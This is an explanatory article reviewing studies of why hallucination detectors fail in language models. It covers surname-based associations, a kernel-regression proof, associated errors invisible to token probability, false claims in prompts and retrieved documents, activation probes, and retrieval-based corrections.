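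In another version, the wording of a question hinted at the person's profession. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without this hint, but its AUROC fell sharply as the hint grew stronger.

The experiment's definition of hallucination is unusual. With $\rho$ at 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time for new people from the same population, so high confidence in it is justified. The detectors failed to separate remembered facts from good guesses, but that is a different task from separating true statements from false ones. The failure still matters to anyone asking about a particular person, because the probability doesn't show whether the model has any information about that person beyond the surname.

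### Training models to refuse

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. They then tested models with 100 million to a billion parameters on 5,000 people from the training data and 5,000 others.

As $\rho$ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and answered fewer questions about familiar ones correctly. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals, not wrong answers, so the models were increasingly confusing the two groups. Larger models did no better. The paper's abstract calls these hallucinations "immune to model scaling", but this experiment can't establish that because a billion parameters is small by current standards.

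### A proof for a simpler model

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation, using a model that predicts whether a point on a sphere has the label +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the points have the same label, which represents a strong pattern. Elsewhere, the two labels are equally likely, so the model can learn a point's label only by memorising it. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output.

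In a region where 99% of the labels are +1, the average label is:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

Wang and colleagues prove that, as the training data grows, the model's confidence at new points in the patterned regions approaches 0.98, even though the model has memorised every training label. Its guesses there will therefore eventually pass any fixed threshold below 0.98, including the 1% that are wrong. A model that responded only to points almost identical to its training examples would avoid this, but it would learn no general patterns.

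The proof covers kernel regression, which makes predictions from a point's similarity to the training examples. It assumes that the similarity function and the pattern are sufficiently smooth and that no two training points coincide. It also needs either the number of input dimensions to grow with the data or the similarity function to have a narrow spike. Neural networks behave like kernel regression only in the limit of extremely wide layers, so the proof applies to real language models only by analogy.

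It also doesn't rule out thresholds between 0.98 and 1. The model fits its training labels exactly, so its confidence on them is 1, and a threshold of 0.99 would in principle separate them from guesses. But that threshold would also reject all the correct guesses.

### Associations in real models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the names and terms in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.079 for the wrong answer and 0.010 for the right one.

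Models, including GPT-5, stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently when the associations were stronger. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 30B, most detectors were barely better than chance when the association was strongest. The team didn't control the associations in this test, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to these results.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors based on associations from other errors. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. A model might answer "Chicago" because the two names so often occur together. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught law there.)

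For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated | Mistral, other errors |
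|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Token probability worked well on most errors but was no better than guessing on associated ones. An overall AUROC would not show this difference. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so the AUROC for all errors would be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or 0.80.

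The contrast comes partly from how the team sorted the errors. Blocking the subject's name can change the probabilities most when the model was already confident, so the "associated" group probably contains the more confident errors. This may be why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5.

Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. For Llama, they made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often, so they may see more associated errors than the overall 16% suggests.

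These errors were also harder to train away. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The same training on other errors produced a refusal rate of 82%. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that further training and self-reflection work less well against wrong answers with abnormally high confidence. It links such errors to noise in the data and to how training proceeds.

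### Two answers with the same probability

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.95 both as the city where Obama taught law, which is true, and as the city where he was born, which is false. Any probability threshold will either accept both answers or flag both. Recalibration can't help, because it would change both probabilities in the same way.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can give false answers a high probability. If it gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.95, 950 should be right and 50 wrong. Finding the 50 errors requires information other than that probability, from inside the model or from an outside source.

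### A false claim in the prompt

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) examined falsehoods in the prompt. In their opening example, they asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was. Given only the question, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was right when its training data was collected. When they first told it, falsely, that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump. When they only told it to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know.

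The paper gives five logits for the first token in each case. The table converts them into probabilities, which are slightly too high because the calculation leaves out all other tokens. The last column shows EU, Ma and colleagues' measure of missing knowledge, calculated from the same five logits.

| Added text | First token written | Its logit | Next highest logit shown | Probability | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
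| None | Joe | 30.62 | 25.87 | 0.98 | 0.045 |
| False claim | Ol | 45.28 | 32.04 | above 0.9999 | 0.033 |
| Neutral instruction | I | 23.25 | 21.00 | 0.87 | 0.051 |

The false answer scores as the most certain on both measures. A detector with a probability threshold of 0.95 would accept it and flag only the admission of ignorance.

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which come with passages that contain the right answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading versions of the passages for 2,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,000 Natural Questions. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic, answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini also graded the answers. They called a question mostly right if more than 60% of its answers were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer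 than 40% were.

Correct passages moved the share of right answers towards 100% on most questions, and misleading passages moved it towards zero on most. For questions that went from mostly right without a passage to mostly wrong with a misleading one, EU became more concentrated at low values in all three models. It should have risen if the conflict between the passage and what the model had learned made the model less certain. The effect was strongest in Gemma, while Fanar's average hardly moved. According to an extended version of the paper, EU stayed relatively stable in GPT-OSS-20B on Natural Questions.

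The extended version also includes the prompt used with the passages, in which the team told the models to answer only from the sources provided. A model that repeated a false claim was therefore following instructions and reporting its source correctly. The measure also has a weakness, because the team averaged EU over the ten most certain tokens in each response, which may not include the false name or date. They also didn't report how token probabilities changed across the full set of questions.

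*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) reports the average negative log probability of ten sampled answers to PopQA questions, shown in the table. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for documents and adding them to the prompt.

| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| Irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.94 |
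| Found by keyword search | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Chosen as relevant | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Even an irrelevant document made the models more certain on average. With another search method, Llama 2's uncertainty fell from 1.01 to 0.56 when the document changed a right answer to a wrong one, although this drop wasn't statistically significant. It fell further, from 1.42 to 0.30, when the document changed a wrong answer to a right one. The probabilities therefore still gave some information about which answers were right, but a threshold chosen without documents would accept too many errors once documents were added.

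### A classifier on internal activations

Zhou and colleagues propose using uncertainty to choose which tokens to examine, rather than directly as a score. They compute EU for each token, select the most or least certain tokens, and average the model's internal activations at those positions. A logistic regression trained on answers marked right or wrong then predicts whether a new answer is reliable. This white-box method requires access to the activations, so logprobs from an API aren't enough.

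The table compares its AUROC with that of the average logprob and of a simpler classifier that uses only the response's final token.

| Model and questions | Average logprob | Selected tokens | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.734 | 0.706 |
| Fanar, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| Fanar, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.790 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
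| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.812 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.635 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.834 |

The classifier helped most on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and barely helped on TriviaQA. Selecting tokens by uncertainty added little. The classifier that did this and the one that didn't both had a mean AUROC of 0.77, although the team reported only the best of several selections for the first.

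These tests had no misleading passages, so they don't show that the classifier can catch the errors that motivated it. Showing that would require testing it on the answers the false passages produced.

### Adding outside evidence

An outside source can separate true answers from false ones that have the same probability. Of the 1,000 answers at 0.95, 50 are false. A checker with access to documents that supported 90% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones would flag 95 true answers and 45 false ones. About 32% of its flags would be right, compared with 5% for flags at random, and only five false answers would pass. Varshney and colleagues similarly caught far more false concepts with web search than with the model's own memory.

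This works only if the source's errors differ from the model's. If the source contains the same falsehoods that the model learned, the checker may support 90% of the false answers too. It would then flag 95 true answers and five false ones, which is no better than flagging answers at random.

Retrieval can also introduce errors the model wouldn't otherwise make. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) found that models relied heavily on supplied documents whether or not the documents contained the right answer, and relied on them more when the models expressed uncertainty.

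Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that compares the answers given with and without the document and checks whether the document supports each one. In the version that uses MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, the uncertainty score $U$ becomes:

$$U_{\text{new}} = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,U$$

$E$ measures whether the two answers agree, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the document supports the original and new answers. All three range from 0 to 1. For Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

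But the method assumes that the document is true. Suppose the model changes its answer because of a false document that fully supports the new answer and contradicts the old one. Then $E$ and $R_1$ are 0 and $R_2$ is 1, so the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.30 and makes the false answer look even more reliable.
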